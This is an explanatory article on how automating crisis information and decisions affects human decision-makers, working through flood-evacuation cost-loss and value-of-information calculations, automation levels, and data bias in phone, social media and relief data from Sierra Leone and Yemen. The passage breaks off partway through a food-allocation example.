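# Automating information and decisions in crises: effects on human decision-makers

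## Decisions in a crisis and the stages that can be automated

Automation in crisis management is the use of machines to collect information about an emergency, analyse it, choose a response or carry it out. Flood agencies, health services, relief organisations and governments use automated systems before, during and after disasters. Some are old and simple, like a river gauge wired to a siren. Many newer systems rely on artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that learns patterns from past data and uses them to predict, classify or summarise.

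A flood illustrates where automation can be used in a crisis decision. Suppose heavy rain is falling upstream of a river town, and the town's emergency manager must decide by evening whether to order two low-lying districts to evacuate. Ordering too late puts people on flooded roads, while an unnecessary order moves hospital patients at night and may make residents slower to obey the next one.

Gauges and satellites can measure rainfall and river height automatically, and a forecast model can turn those measurements into a prediction. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tested an AI model on Storm Henk, which flooded parts of Belgium in January 2024. According to ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), the model predicted the flood at one river station up to six days before the water peaked. Other software can recommend that the manager evacuate the two districts. Software can also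 send the warning automatically, as it does in a system for the Indian city of Vijayawada described in *AI Flood Warning System for Andhra Pradesh Cities* (2026), by the news agency IANS.

### What sets crisis decisions apart

A crisis is a severe threat to a society's basic values or functioning that demands an immediate response under uncertainty. In *AI for crisis decisions* (2024), Tina Comes, who studies decision-making in disasters, summarizes what is distinctive about decisions made under these conditions.

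Crisis decisions differ from ordinary planning most obviously in the time available. In ordinary planning, people take longer over choices with longer-term effects, so a city may spend years planning a new flood defence. In a crisis, people have to make such choices quickly. Governments adopted lockdowns and travel bans against Covid-19 very quickly, with a poor understanding of some of their effects. After a disaster, officials hurry to rebuild what stood there before, even where the old layout contributed to the damage. Waiting for better information can also cause harm, for example when floodwater is still rising.

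The decisions also have to be made at the same time. While the manager of the river town decides whether to evacuate, someone has to close roads, open shelters, find buses and answer the press.

Goals also shift during a crisis. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), a book on how people decide outside the laboratory, opens with a fire commander who arrives at a four-storey apartment building and sees no smoke at the front. The commander looks through a basement window at the side, sees that the laundry chute is burning, and sends the crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above. The crew report that the fire has already spread past them, and smoke then pours from the eaves. The commander calls a second unit and, within minutes, changes the goal from saving the building to getting people out, with the crew searching room by room for residents.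 Everyone escapes, but the building is gutted.

Many actions in a crisis are irreversible. Comes points out that this is hard to reconcile with standard advice on designing AI that people can control, which recommends small steps that users can undo. For example, nobody can undo a night-time hospital evacuation if the forecast improves.

All this produces two kinds of overload. Cognitive overload means a person faces more information and choices than they can process. Moral overload means a person has more obligations than they can meet, as when the only boat crew had to choose between the care home and the school. In earlier research, Comes and colleagues found that decision-makers in this position concentrate on local, operational matters with immediate effects and tend to neglect long-term consequences.

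### Four stages and a scale of authority

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual framework for classifying what a machine can take over. It was meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The paper defines automation broadly, as a device or system that does all or part of something a person used to do or could do, so the machine doesn't have to be clever or better than the person.

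Their model has four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, choice of action, and execution. A designer can automate each stage a little or a lot, as the flood example shows.

| Stage | A little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gauges send every reading to a screen | Software filters the readings and shows only those it classes as urgent |
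| Information analysis | A chart extends the river's recent rise a few hours ahead | A model combines rain, soil and terrain into one risk level per district |
| Choice of action | Software lists the possible responses | Software selects one response |
| Execution | Staff send a prepared message | The system sends the message itself |

A ten-point scale describes how much authority a machine has to choose and carry out actions. It grew out of Sheridan's work in the 1970s on the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything without help from the computer. At level 10 the computer selects the action and carries it out without consulting or informing anyone. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. The difference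 between levels 5 and 6 matters most in emergencies. If the manager of the river town is stuck on the telephone when the deadline passes, a level 6 system warns both districts, while a level 5 system warns nobody because it still needs approval.

The degree of automation is how much the machine does overall. It rises as automation extends to later stages and as the machine gains authority within a stage. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers choose the degree by first considering its effects on people's mental workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skills, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

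The stages are somewhat less distinct in real emergencies. When a script gathers social media posts about a flood, the machine acquires data that thousands of residents have written. The model also describes one operator with one machine, which Comes considers unrepresentative of a crisis. Still, the stages can be used to describe fairly precisely what a given system does. All the applications that Comes lists automate analysis. Fewer automate the whole chain from measurement to action, notably those used when people have only seconds to act, as with earthquake warnings.

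### Three uses of decision theory

Decision theory is the study of choice under uncertainty, and people put it to three different uses. The normative use works out what an ideally rational person would choose. A common standard is to pick the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the loss in each possible state of the world, weighted by the probability of that state and added up. Say that the chance of flooding in the two districts is 10 percent, that an evacuation costs 2 million euros, and that a flood would cause 50 million euros of harm to people still at home, all of which the evacuation would prevent. Then:

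- Expected loss from staying: 0.10 × 50 million = 5 million
- Expected loss from evacuating: 2 million, whether the flood comes or not

The rational choice is to evacuate, although nine times out of ten the streets will stay dry. (Putting deaths and injuries on the same scale as bus hire is itself a moral choice, and the arithmetic cannot make it.)

A descriptive theory is meant to explain and predict what people actually do. For example, a manager who evacuated the same districts last month for a flood that never came might well hold off at 10 percent. A prescriptive theory is meant to show what would help people choose better, given their limited time and attention. Marvin Cohen, a contributor to the volume by Klein and colleagues, argues that decision aids should support better versions of the strategies their users already prefer. For the manager, this might mean a prompt to imagine the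 evening going wrong instead of a table of expected losses.

Automation raises normative, descriptive and prescriptive questions. For a new forecast, the normative question is whether it should change the evacuation order, the descriptive question is whether it does, and the prescriptive question is how to present it so that the manager uses it well. People can easily confuse these questions, for instance by assuming that a more accurate forecast must lead to better evacuations.

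### Making sense of a situation

People need some idea of what is going on before they can compare actions. Sensemaking is the process of interpreting a confusing or unfamiliar situation and building an account of it that they can act on. Situation awareness is the resulting state of knowledge. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, describes it as perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The fire commander perceived smoke at the eaves, understood that the fire had travelled up the chute and along the top floor, and anticipated that the crew could not stop it in time.

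The commander did not obviously compare options, and the psychologist Gary Klein has built a theory around this way of deciding. In his recognition-primed decision model, experienced people recognise a situation as typical of a kind they know, which brings a typical course of action to mind. They imagine carrying it out, and if it seems to work, they do it. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the action or turn to the next one that comes to mind.

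In the volume's opening chapter, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly use the fire to criticise earlier research for concentrating on what they call the decision event, in which a person surveys a fixed set of alternatives, weighs the consequences of each against stable goals, and picks one. They accept that an analyst could describe the fire this way, with options such as sending the crew to the roof, wetting down the roof or protecting the neighbouring buildings. But they think this description leaves out much of what the commander was doing, which was mostly working out where the fire was.

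Their criticism has limits. Klein's model describes how experts choose, and it can be correct without showing that they choose well. The commander's first order was based on a reading of the fire that was already out of date. Recognition also depends on having met similar cases, and a mayor may face only one catastrophic flood in a career, while a commander may see hundreds of fires.

If Klein is even partly right, software that ranks courses of action helps with a step that experts often skip, while software that filters the readings or colours the map affects what the expert recognises and so can shape the decision without recommending anything.

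### Comes's argument

In work on crisis management, Comes similarly argues that automating any stage, including the collection of information, changes how people make sense of a crisis. Much of the debate about AI in emergencies instead concerns the moment when a machine takes over the decision.

The argument starts from how people coordinate in a crisis. Police, volunteers, companies, hospitals and residents have to work together without shared fixed rules, and their roles change from hour to hour. They coordinate largely by sharing information and building a common picture of the situation. A system that shapes which information they see, or how it is analysed, therefore shapes that picture. It can also cut managers off from events. Comes and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe warned in 2020 that drones may do this in relief work, and may also erode aid workers' skills. In the river town,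 a manager with a good screen may stop phoning the people who live by the gauges. The screen will show the water level, but it may not show that fallen trees are blocking the bridge.

Comes argues that automation does not simply replace a biased human with a machine, whether or not the machine has biases of its own. People keep interacting with the machine, their behaviour changes under pressure, and early mistakes can persist through later decisions. The popular argument that a machine would be less biased than a stressed person is therefore incomplete, because the outcome depends on both together. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 2000 that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Comes applies this general point to settings where the roles, the goals and the people are all unstable.

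The paper is a research agenda and does not report an experiment. It reviews earlier studies, compares crisis decisions with ordinary planning, and proposes simulation games and computer models of crowds for further study. The argument gives good reason to expect an effect on sensemaking but does not estimate its size. It also does not show that the effect is usually harmful, since a clear map that reaches everyone at once could just as well improve their shared understanding of the situation.

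### What agencies use in 2026

Most of the technology that emergency offices use is well established. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2025 survey of American emergency offices, which found that public alert systems, digital maps, social media and virtual operations centres were widely available at every level of government. Of the eight technologies in the survey, AI was available to the fewest offices. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access to AI as those serving fewer than 50,000. These figures are more than a year old, and use of AI has probably grown since.

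Flood forecasting is further along. ECMWF has run the computing for the European and global flood awareness systems for over 15 years, using physics-based models of how water moves through a landscape. *From Mapping to Prediction*, written for the mapping company Esri (Graham and Speranza, 2026), reports that the US National Water Center has a tool that predicts floods at neighbourhood level. The Vijayawada system forecasts rain 48 hours ahead and warns of flash floods up to six hours ahead. The state government plans to extend it to other cities.

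Emergency managers have also started using language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations. Participants used the models for research, notes, translation, summaries and drafts of incident plans, and some did so through personal accounts. One state official had cut the time needed to prepare a request for federal disaster aid from several days to hours. Some managers worried that less experienced staff would miss errors in the output. The group is too small to show how common any of this is. Most of the uses fall under information analysis, and people still choose and act. Officials named situation awareness as a challenge more often than any other, and participants hoped AI would help most there. One county official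 said that staff were still entering that information by hand in 2026.

Several systems that attract attention are still projects:

- ECMWF is exploring its AI river model as a complement to the physics-based ones. In tests the model raised no false alarms but missed some floods, especially the rarest.
- Dublin plans alerts up to 21 hours before severe weather, according to The Irish Times' *The most valuable thing we can give people is time* (2026).
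- A language model that sorts social media posts during disasters has not yet seen use in one, as Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) makes clear.
- In Germany, researchers are developing automated strategies for moving supplies when infrastructure has failed, a project that Fraunhofer's *AI Models for Crisis Management* (2026) outlines.

Academic research shows a similar gap between the promise of these systems and their use. In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 studies and concluded that the systems still need rigorous evaluation in real conditions.

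Jensen and colleagues at RAND counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that might serve emergency management. About half were built for the field or had been used in it. The count rests almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies themselves, and the team did not test how well the products work. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the International Association of Emergency Managers, cautions in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026) that sales demonstrations often use controlled scenarios and clean data. Agencies also have their own reasons to buy cautiously. When the US Federal Emergency Management Agency estimated that rebuilding parts of its crisis management system would take two to three years and cost at least $16 million, it moved the system to an established supplier's cloud service instead. Most of the products in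 the RAND count need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut.

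## What information is worth when waiting has a cost

Products for emergency agencies are mostly meant to provide more information or provide it faster, and decision theory can put a value on both. The value depends on what the user would otherwise have done, so the same forecast can be useful to one town but not another. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who wrote that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain it only by influencing their users' decisions.

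### The cost-loss rule

This example returns to the manager of the river town, with rounder numbers. The two possible states of the world are flood and no flood, and the two actions are evacuate and stay. Evacuating costs 10 units whether or not the flood comes. A flood costs 100 units if people are still at home, and a timely evacuation prevents all of that loss. The manager's prior probability of a flood, before any new signal arrives, is 20 percent.

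| Loss | Flood (20%) | No flood (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 10 | 10 |
| Stay | 100 | 0 |

The expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for staying and 10 for evacuating, so a manager who has to decide now should evacuate.

The same comparison gives a general rule. If protecting costs C and prevents a loss of L, and the event has probability p, then not protecting costs pL on average. Protecting is therefore worthwhile when pL is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. This fraction is the cost-loss ratio. It is 0.1 in the example, so the manager should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10 percent.

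Meteorologists have used the rule since at least the 1960s to judge whether forecasts are useful. People facing the same storm can have very different ratios. A school that can close for a day at little cost should act on a small probability, while a factory with an expensive shutdown should wait for a larger one. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of ECMWF rain forecast for Europe in the summer of 2014. One was a single detailed forecast, and the other was an ensemble, in which forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce the event. The single forecast had no value for users with very high or very low ratios, who would have done better to rely on the long-run frequency of rain. The ensemble was valuable to a much wider range of users, because each could act at the probability that suited their ratio.

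### What a warning is worth

Suppose the town can get flood warnings from a forecast system. The system issues a warning 90 percent of the time when a flood is coming (its hit rate) and 10 percent of the time when no flood is coming (its false alarm rate).

Bayes' rule tells the manager how far to revise the prior after seeing the signal. It is easiest to follow with counts. In 1,000 evenings like this one, 200 bring a flood, and the system warns of 180 of them. The other 800 are dry, and the system gives a false warning on 80. That makes 260 warnings, of which 180 precede a flood:

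P(flood | warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

On the 740 evenings without a warning, there are 20 floods, a chance of 2.7 percent. Since 69 percent is above the 10 percent threshold and 2.7 percent is below it, the manager should evacuate after a warning and stay otherwise. The expected loss has two parts:

- Evacuations: 0.26 × 10 = 2.6
- Floods the system missed: 0.02 × 100 = 2.0

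The total is 4.6, compared with 10 for deciding without the warning. The difference, 5.4, is the value of information and the most the town should pay for the warning on such an evening.

With a perfect forecast, the town would evacuate only on the 20 percent of evenings with a flood, and its expected loss would fall to 2. A perfect forecast would be worth 8, so the imperfect warning provides about two thirds of the possible gain. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) use this fraction to score forecasts in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, with the long-run frequency of the event as the prior. The score can be negative, because following a poor forecast can be worse than ignoring it.

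Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the general theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. In another paper in the collection, James Matheson compares the value of analysis with its cost. His example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost. It could find out exactly by building a prototype, but that would cost $20,000 and improve the expected result by only about $10,400. A complete analysis would cost $3,000 and improve the result by about $3,500. Even with no deadline, the company's best choice was to stop after a rough simulation with just three random draws, which cost $1,450 and improved the result by about $2,300.

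### The cost of waiting

In a flood, the main drawback of getting more information is often the time it takes. Suppose that waiting for the warning reduces the protection evacuation provides by a share k, because roads flood or residents are asleep. If k is 0.2, an evacuation after the warning still costs 10 but prevents only 80 of the 100 units of loss.

The delay adds to the loss only when a flood comes and the system has warned of it, which happens on 18 percent of evenings. When the system misses a flood, the town suffers the full loss anyway. Waiting therefore adds 0.18 × 100k, or 18k, to the expected loss, which becomes 4.6 + 18k. The loss from evacuating at once is still 10, so waiting is better only when k is below 0.30.

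When staff produce a warning manually, they telephone the gauge keepers, enter the readings and run the forecast, and k has reached 0.35 by the time the warning is ready. When the same warning is produced automatically, k is 0.05.

| Course of action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Evacuate at once | 10.0 |
| Wait for the manual warning (k = 0.35) | 10.9 |
| Wait for the automated warning (k = 0.05) | 5.5 |

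The manual and automated warnings are equally accurate, but the manual one comes too late to be worth waiting for. The automated one comes soon enough to nearly halve the expected loss. The gain from automation is 4.5 if the manager would otherwise have evacuated at once, and 5.4 if the manager would have waited for the manual warning.

Speed can also be worth more than accuracy. A perfect forecast that arrives at k = 0.35 leaves an expected loss of 9. A much cruder system, with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent, leaves an expected loss of 8 if it arrives at k = 0.05. This ranking depends on the numbers. On a slowly rising river, where k stays near zero for days, the perfect forecast would leave the smaller loss.

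Zhu and colleagues also divide the loss into a part that protection can prevent and a part it cannot. The second part cancels out of their formula because the user suffers it with or without the forecast. It doesn't cancel in the flood example, because the manager could have avoided that loss by leaving early.

Evacuating a coast before a hurricane takes days, so officials have to commit while the storm could still go elsewhere. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* uses a model based on historical storm tracks to show that officials who accept at most a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76 percent of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90 percent. Accepting a 76 percent false-alarm rate can be sensible under the cost-loss rule, because an evacuation with a 24 percent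 chance of proving necessary is still worthwhile at a ratio of 0.1.

Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, used US hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to calculate the benefit of deciding later. In some regions where officials need 48 to 72 hours to prepare, each six-hour cut in that time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent. Officials who can prepare faster can wait for a better forecast before they decide.

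One weakness of the simple model is that it treats waiting as a single choice. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, point out that the usual cost-loss analysis ignores the value of waiting for updated forecasts. They model a series of linked decisions in which the official expects later forecasts to be more accurate and plans for them. The official may then sensibly wait even when the probability exceeds C/L, if the next forecast is due soon and leaves time to act.

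The answer also depends on which losses the town counts. PreventionWeb's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a study led by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson that added injuries and the long-term consequences of forecast errors, such as lost public trust, to the usual costs. Suppose each unnecessary evacuation of the river town adds another 5 units of loss because residents become less willing to obey. Evacuating at once then has an expected loss of 14, and following an immediate warning has an expected loss of 5. The warning's value rises from 5.4 to 9, and waiting is worthwhile until k reaches 0.50. Concern for public trust is therefore a reason to wait longer for a good signal, but only if it will arrive in time.

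### How each stage of automation enters the calculation

Automating information acquisition changes the signal and its delay, k. More gauges can raise the hit rate, and automatic transmission can lower k. But more gauges can also raise k, for example when a system waits for readings from every gauge before it reports anything.

Automated analysis changes the probability the manager works with. People often mistake a system's 90 percent detection rate for the chance of flooding after a warning. On the evening in the example, this mistake does no harm, because the true figure of 69 percent leads to the same action. But on an evening with a prior of 1 percent, a warning raises the chance of a flood to only about 8 percent. The manager should stay, and anyone who reads the warning as 90 percent will evacuate unnecessarily. Software that correctly combines the prior with the signal would prevent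 this.

Automating the choice of action also sets the threshold for acting. A program that recommends evacuation only when a flood is more likely than not has a threshold of 0.5. That threshold is right only if an evacuation costs half as much as an unprotected flood, but in this town it costs a tenth as much. Given only the prior, the program would recommend staying, for an expected loss of 20 instead of 10. The recommendation would be wrong for this town even if the forecast probability were accurate.

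Execution also adds to delay, because after the manager decides, residents still have to receive the order, understand it and decide to leave. *The coupled spread of information and potential-driven motion in evacuating agent populations* (2026), a simulation of how warnings spread through a moving crowd, supports sending direct and repeated alerts to shorten this period instead of investing in evacuation routes alone. Nobody has yet calibrated the model on a real evacuation, so this is a hypothesis to test. The arithmetic of k gives some reason to take it seriously, though, since an agency that saves an hour by automating its forecast gains little if the order then takes three hours to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

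### Information that cannot change the decision

A signal has value only if at least one possible result would change the manager's action. Suppose the prior is 60 percent instead of 20. If the system gives no warning, the chance of a flood falls to about 14 percent, which is still above the 10 percent threshold. The manager should evacuate either way, so the system is worth nothing and waiting for it does harm. With a prior of half a percent, even a warning leaves the chance below the threshold, and the manager should stay. This system is worth having only when the prior is between about 1 and 50 percent. Its value peaks at 7.2 units when the prior is 10 percent, where the manager has no reason to prefer either action.

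People often want information even when it cannot change their decision. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave participants a problem with made-up diseases. A patient has an 80 percent chance of having "globoma" and a 10 percent chance of having each of two other diseases. Each disease has its own treatment. A scan is equally likely to be positive or negative for globoma, always positive for the second disease, and always negative for the third. Out of 100 such patients, 50 would test positive and 50 negative, and 40 in each group would have globoma. The chance of globoma is still 80 percent after either result, so the doctor should treat globoma in both cases. Many participants said they would order the scan, even if it was expensive.

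Waiting for useless information can also change the decision. *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information* (Bastardi and Shafir, 1998) describes an experiment in which students played a loan officer considering a mortgage application. When they knew the applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000, 71 percent rejected the application. A second group heard that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could find out which the next day. Most of them should have rejected the application immediately, since even the smaller debt was enough to put most people off. Instead, 75 percent waited. They then learned that the debt was $5,000, and only 44 percent of the whole group ended up rejecting the application. Bastardi and Shafir think that people give a fact more weight when they have waited for it than when they knew it from the start. The students who waited may also have been influenced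 by hearing the better of the two possible figures.

Professionals are susceptible too. Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla (2001), in *The Beguiling Pursuit of More Information*, tested whether clinicians decide differently when they seek out information than when they receive it. In one scenario, Princeton University reports, 65 percent of dialysis nurses were willing to donate a kidney to a relative if they had first chosen to take a compatibility test, compared with 44 percent if they knew from the start that they were compatible.

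One explanation is that people want to feel confident when they commit to a choice. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, hid a $20 prize in one of two boxes. Box A had either a 60 percent or a 100 percent chance of holding the prize, so it was the better choice in both cases. Participants could pay 50 cents to learn which chance applied, and 18 of 23 did. When another group first had to say which box they would choose in each case, 11 of 21 still paid, so failure to think ahead cannot be the whole explanation. A third group could buy the information only after choosing, and only one of 21 did.

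None of these experiments involved an emergency, and participants lost little or nothing by waiting, so they don't show that an official would wait for one more reading while a river rises. But automated systems make new readings frequent and easy to get, which probably makes it more tempting to wait for the next one. A manager can guard against this by deciding in advance which result would change the evacuation order. If no result would, the order should go out now, though the forecast may still help with a different decision, such as how many shelters to open.

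### When nobody knows the probability

A common objection is that nobody knows the probabilities in a real crisis. *Decision Theory*, an introduction for philosophers, uses the term "ambiguity" for partial ignorance of the relevant probabilities. Weather forecasters can reduce ambiguity by checking past forecasts against what happened. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an event happens only 40 percent of the time when half the runs in an ensemble predict it, so forecasters can report 40 percent instead of 50. This kind of correction needs a long record, which doesn't exist for a new virus or for a flood larger than any a town has measured.

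To apply the cost-loss rule, however, the manager only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 10 percent. If the experts' estimates run from 15 to 40 percent, evacuation is the right choice under all of them, despite the wide disagreement. The disagreement is a serious problem when the estimates run from 2 to 30 percent, because they fall on both sides of the threshold.

One alternative is minimax regret, a rule that uses no probabilities. Regret is the difference between the loss from an action in a given state and the smallest loss possible in that state. The manager finds the largest regret for each action and picks the action with the smallest one.

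| Regret | Flood | No flood | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay | 90 | 0 | 90 |

A manager who follows this rule evacuates, which seems reasonable when the chance of a flood is 20 percent. But the table doesn't depend on that chance, so the manager would also evacuate if it were one in a thousand. Over a thousand such evenings, the town would spend 10,000 units on evacuations to avoid, on average, one flood costing 100. Residents would presumably stop obeying long before then. With two states and two actions, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as assuming a 50 percent chance of flooding. The manager is therefore in effect using a probability that may be far from the evidence.

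Minimax regret also makes no use of the warning. The regrets in the table stay the same when the system gives no warning, so the manager evacuates anyway. A more careful version of the rule compares whole plans, including waiting and evacuating only if the warning comes. With no delay, this plan is slightly better than evacuating at once, with a worst average regret of 9 instead of 10. But once waiting removes just over 1 percent of evacuation's protection, the manager again evacuates every time. Minimax regret makes most sense for a rare decision with almost no evidence behind it. A town that faces heavy rain several times a year has evidence and would lose a lot by ignoring it.

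### When experts decide differently

The other main objection is that experienced people decide by recognition, as in Klein's model, and do not weight losses by their probabilities. The usual reply is that the expected-loss rule is a standard for judging decisions, so it needn't describe how people make them. However the two managers reach their decisions, one who waits for the slow manual warning has an expected loss 0.9 higher than one who evacuates at once.

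Experts' intuition is more reliable in some settings than in others, so it is useful to have a standard that doesn't depend on the experts themselves. Krasuski (2015), in *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*, draws on a joint paper by Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about expert judgement. They concluded that intuition can become a real skill where patterns are reliable and people get a great deal of practice with good feedback. Krasuski estimates that this takes tens of thousands of hours of practice, and notes that the most experienced fire commander in Warsaw had spent 1,256 hours in command. That figure excludes years of attending fires under someone else's command, which must also teach something. Even so, the gap is a good reason to check commanders' choices against something other than their own confidence.

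Such a check needs many cases because a good decision can turn out badly. A manager who rightly stays when the chance of a flood is 3 percent will sometimes see the town flood. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff explains in *Human Decision Making* that when outcomes are uncertain, better decisions show up only in the long run. An agency that handles hundreds of storms can compare its record with the standard, but a mayor who has faced one catastrophic flood cannot learn much from how it ended.

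The reply also assumes that someone has already listed the states, the actions and the losses. Fischhoff notes that people can only choose between options they have thought of, and that they may not have decided how to trade one goal against another. They may also reasonably want something other than the lowest loss from this one decision, such as consistency with earlier decisions or trust among the people who have to carry it out. Some of these aims can go into the table as extra losses, as with public trust above. If officials disagree about how many units a life is worth, or whether to count it in units at all, they cannot use the model to settle the disagreement.

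Krasuski proposes that computers fill in the table for the commander. Sensors would report heat and gas levels, the positions of firefighters and the locations of residents' phones, and models would estimate the possible states, the available actions and their outcomes. Such a system could do the calculation much faster than a person. But in the apartment fire that Klein and colleagues describe, the fire had already climbed the laundry chute. If the table had no row for that possibility, it would have favoured the same mistaken first order that the commander gave.

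## Biased inputs and why people fail to correct them

The river town's warning system made errors at known rates that were the same wherever the flood came, but data about people in need seldom have such regular errors. After a flood, a district that still has electricity may send hundreds of messages, while one in worse trouble sends a few dozen. Data bias is a systematic difference like this between a dataset and the people or events it should represent. It often enters at the first stage, information acquisition, and a manager who sees only the finished map may have no sign that anyone is missing from it.

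### Who appears in the data

Much automated data collection relies on devices people already carry. Phone operators keep call detail records, which log the time of each call and the mast that handled it, and app companies collect GPS positions. Analysts can use either source to estimate how many people have left a disaster area, and this is faster than a survey. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) points out that phone records also show where displaced people came from and where they went, which evacuation centres do not systematically register.

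Phone data cover only people with phones, and often only one operator's customers. Phone owners tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole, and each operator's market share varies between places and groups. Blumenstock and Eagle found that phone users in Rwanda were substantially wealthier and better educated than the general population (cited in the review *Poverty Mapping*, 2026). GPS data from apps have similar gaps. According to *One country, multiple portraits* (2026), these gaps vary by data source and area, so two suppliers can give an agency different pictures of the same country.

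The people missing from the data may also be the ones a disaster hurts most. *Neighborhood Deprivation Shapes Post-Flood Population Losses in Pune and Bandung* (2026) uses phone locations to study how floods in an Indian and an Indonesian city reduced the population of poorer neighbourhoods. The researchers think their data probably underrepresent older people, women and people on low incomes, so the true effect of deprivation may be larger than they estimated. They could not check this because surveys of how people move during disasters are scarce in the region, which was also part of the reason they used phone data.

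Social media data depend on people choosing to post. Earlier research summarised in *Bridging the Urban Divide* (2026) found that White users were overrepresented in Twitter discussions of disasters, while Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented, by amounts that varied between regions.

Sensors and satellites do not depend on people owning phones, but their data also has gaps. A river gauge measures water only where it is installed, so a stream without one can flood unnoticed. Storm clouds block ordinary satellite cameras. Radar works through clouds but has trouble detecting water between tall buildings. An image may also show a missing roof but not that the family below has run out of insulin.

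People who collect data by hand usually know which places they missed. A surveyor who could not cross a river, for example, can name the villages on the other side. But when a script downloads social media posts, the resulting table doesn't show whether a district has few posts because it is safe or because it has lost its phone network.

### Ebola in Sierra Leone

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, some researchers had high hopes for phone records. The commentary *Containing the Ebola Outbreak* (2014) argued that call records could help explain how people moved around the region, and that operators were already collecting them in real time while health agencies hardly used them. The anthropologist Erikson (2018), in *Cell Phones as an Anticipatory Technology*, later argued that phones in Sierra Leone had been a poor way to track contagion, because a phone there did not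 reliably correspond to one owner or one identity. Tracking a phone therefore did not necessarily mean tracking one person who might be infected.

The official case counts may have had a related problem. In *On the interplay of data and cognitive bias in crisis information management*, Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022) compare two maps of Sierra Leone from the epidemic, one of mobile phone coverage and a World Health Organization map of Ebola hot spots. The areas with reported cases match the areas with coverage, which the researchers take as a clear sign that poor access and poor coverage had hampered reporting.

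The maps are suggestive but not conclusive, because companies build phone masts where many people live and travel, and Ebola also spreads more easily in such places. The maps might therefore look alike even if every case had been reported. Separating the two explanations requires evidence that did not pass through the same reporting system. Dalziel, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic*, used deaths outside hospital to estimate how many cases had gone unreported in Sierra Leone and how reporting rates varied between places. Their analysis came after the epidemic, too late for the officials deciding where to send help.

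### The blank areas on Yemen's food maps

In Yemen, some of the gaps exist because powerful people wanted them. Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management*, interviewed 25 managers and analysts from relief and donor organisations working on the country's civil war, and examined 47 reports and datasets. They identify four types of bias:

- Political bias comes from pressure on the figures. One interviewee described reworking numbers 17 times because they did not satisfy donors or agency leaders.
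- Accessibility bias arises when staff cannot reach an area, because of fighting or because the authorities refuse a permit.
- Topical bias arises when some subjects are off limits. Authorities made organisations remove questions about sexual violence, domestic abuse and the recruitment of children into armed groups.
- Sampling bias comes from asking an unrepresentative set of people. In one assessment, 87 percent of the respondents were men.

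The effects are easiest to see in the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the standard assessment that donors and relief organisations use to decide where food aid should go first. On the map that Paulus and colleagues reproduce, the most densely populated parts of Yemen are blank. Most of these are in the north, in contested or Houthi-controlled areas. One interviewee said that the assessments in one year covered only the south, where about 30 percent of the population lived. Readers can see these gaps on the map, but not in a national total calculated from the same data.

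The study is good evidence of how bias arises, since people at every level of the response described it and the documents often confirmed their accounts. It does not measure how much aid went to the wrong places, and it leaves out interviews and documents in Arabic. The researchers expect machine learning to reinforce these biases but did not test this. Much of the data entry in Yemen was manual, partly because authorities did not allow electronic collection, and overworked staff made some mistakes when typing in records. Automation could reduce such mistakes, but it could not restore a question that the authorities had struck from the survey.

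### How a count can reverse the ranking

To see how such gaps affect a decision, suppose the river town has flooded, and 300 people in the east district and 150 in the west need food. Residents can report their need through an app. Many people in the east are old or have no electricity, so only 20 percent of those in need there send a report, compared with 80 percent in the west.

| District | People in need | Reporting rate | Reports |
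|---|---|---|---|
| East | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| West | 150 | 80% | 120 |

The east has twice as many people in need as the west but sends half as many reports. Suppose the town has 300 food parcels, each for one person, and must divide them between the districts before the roads close.

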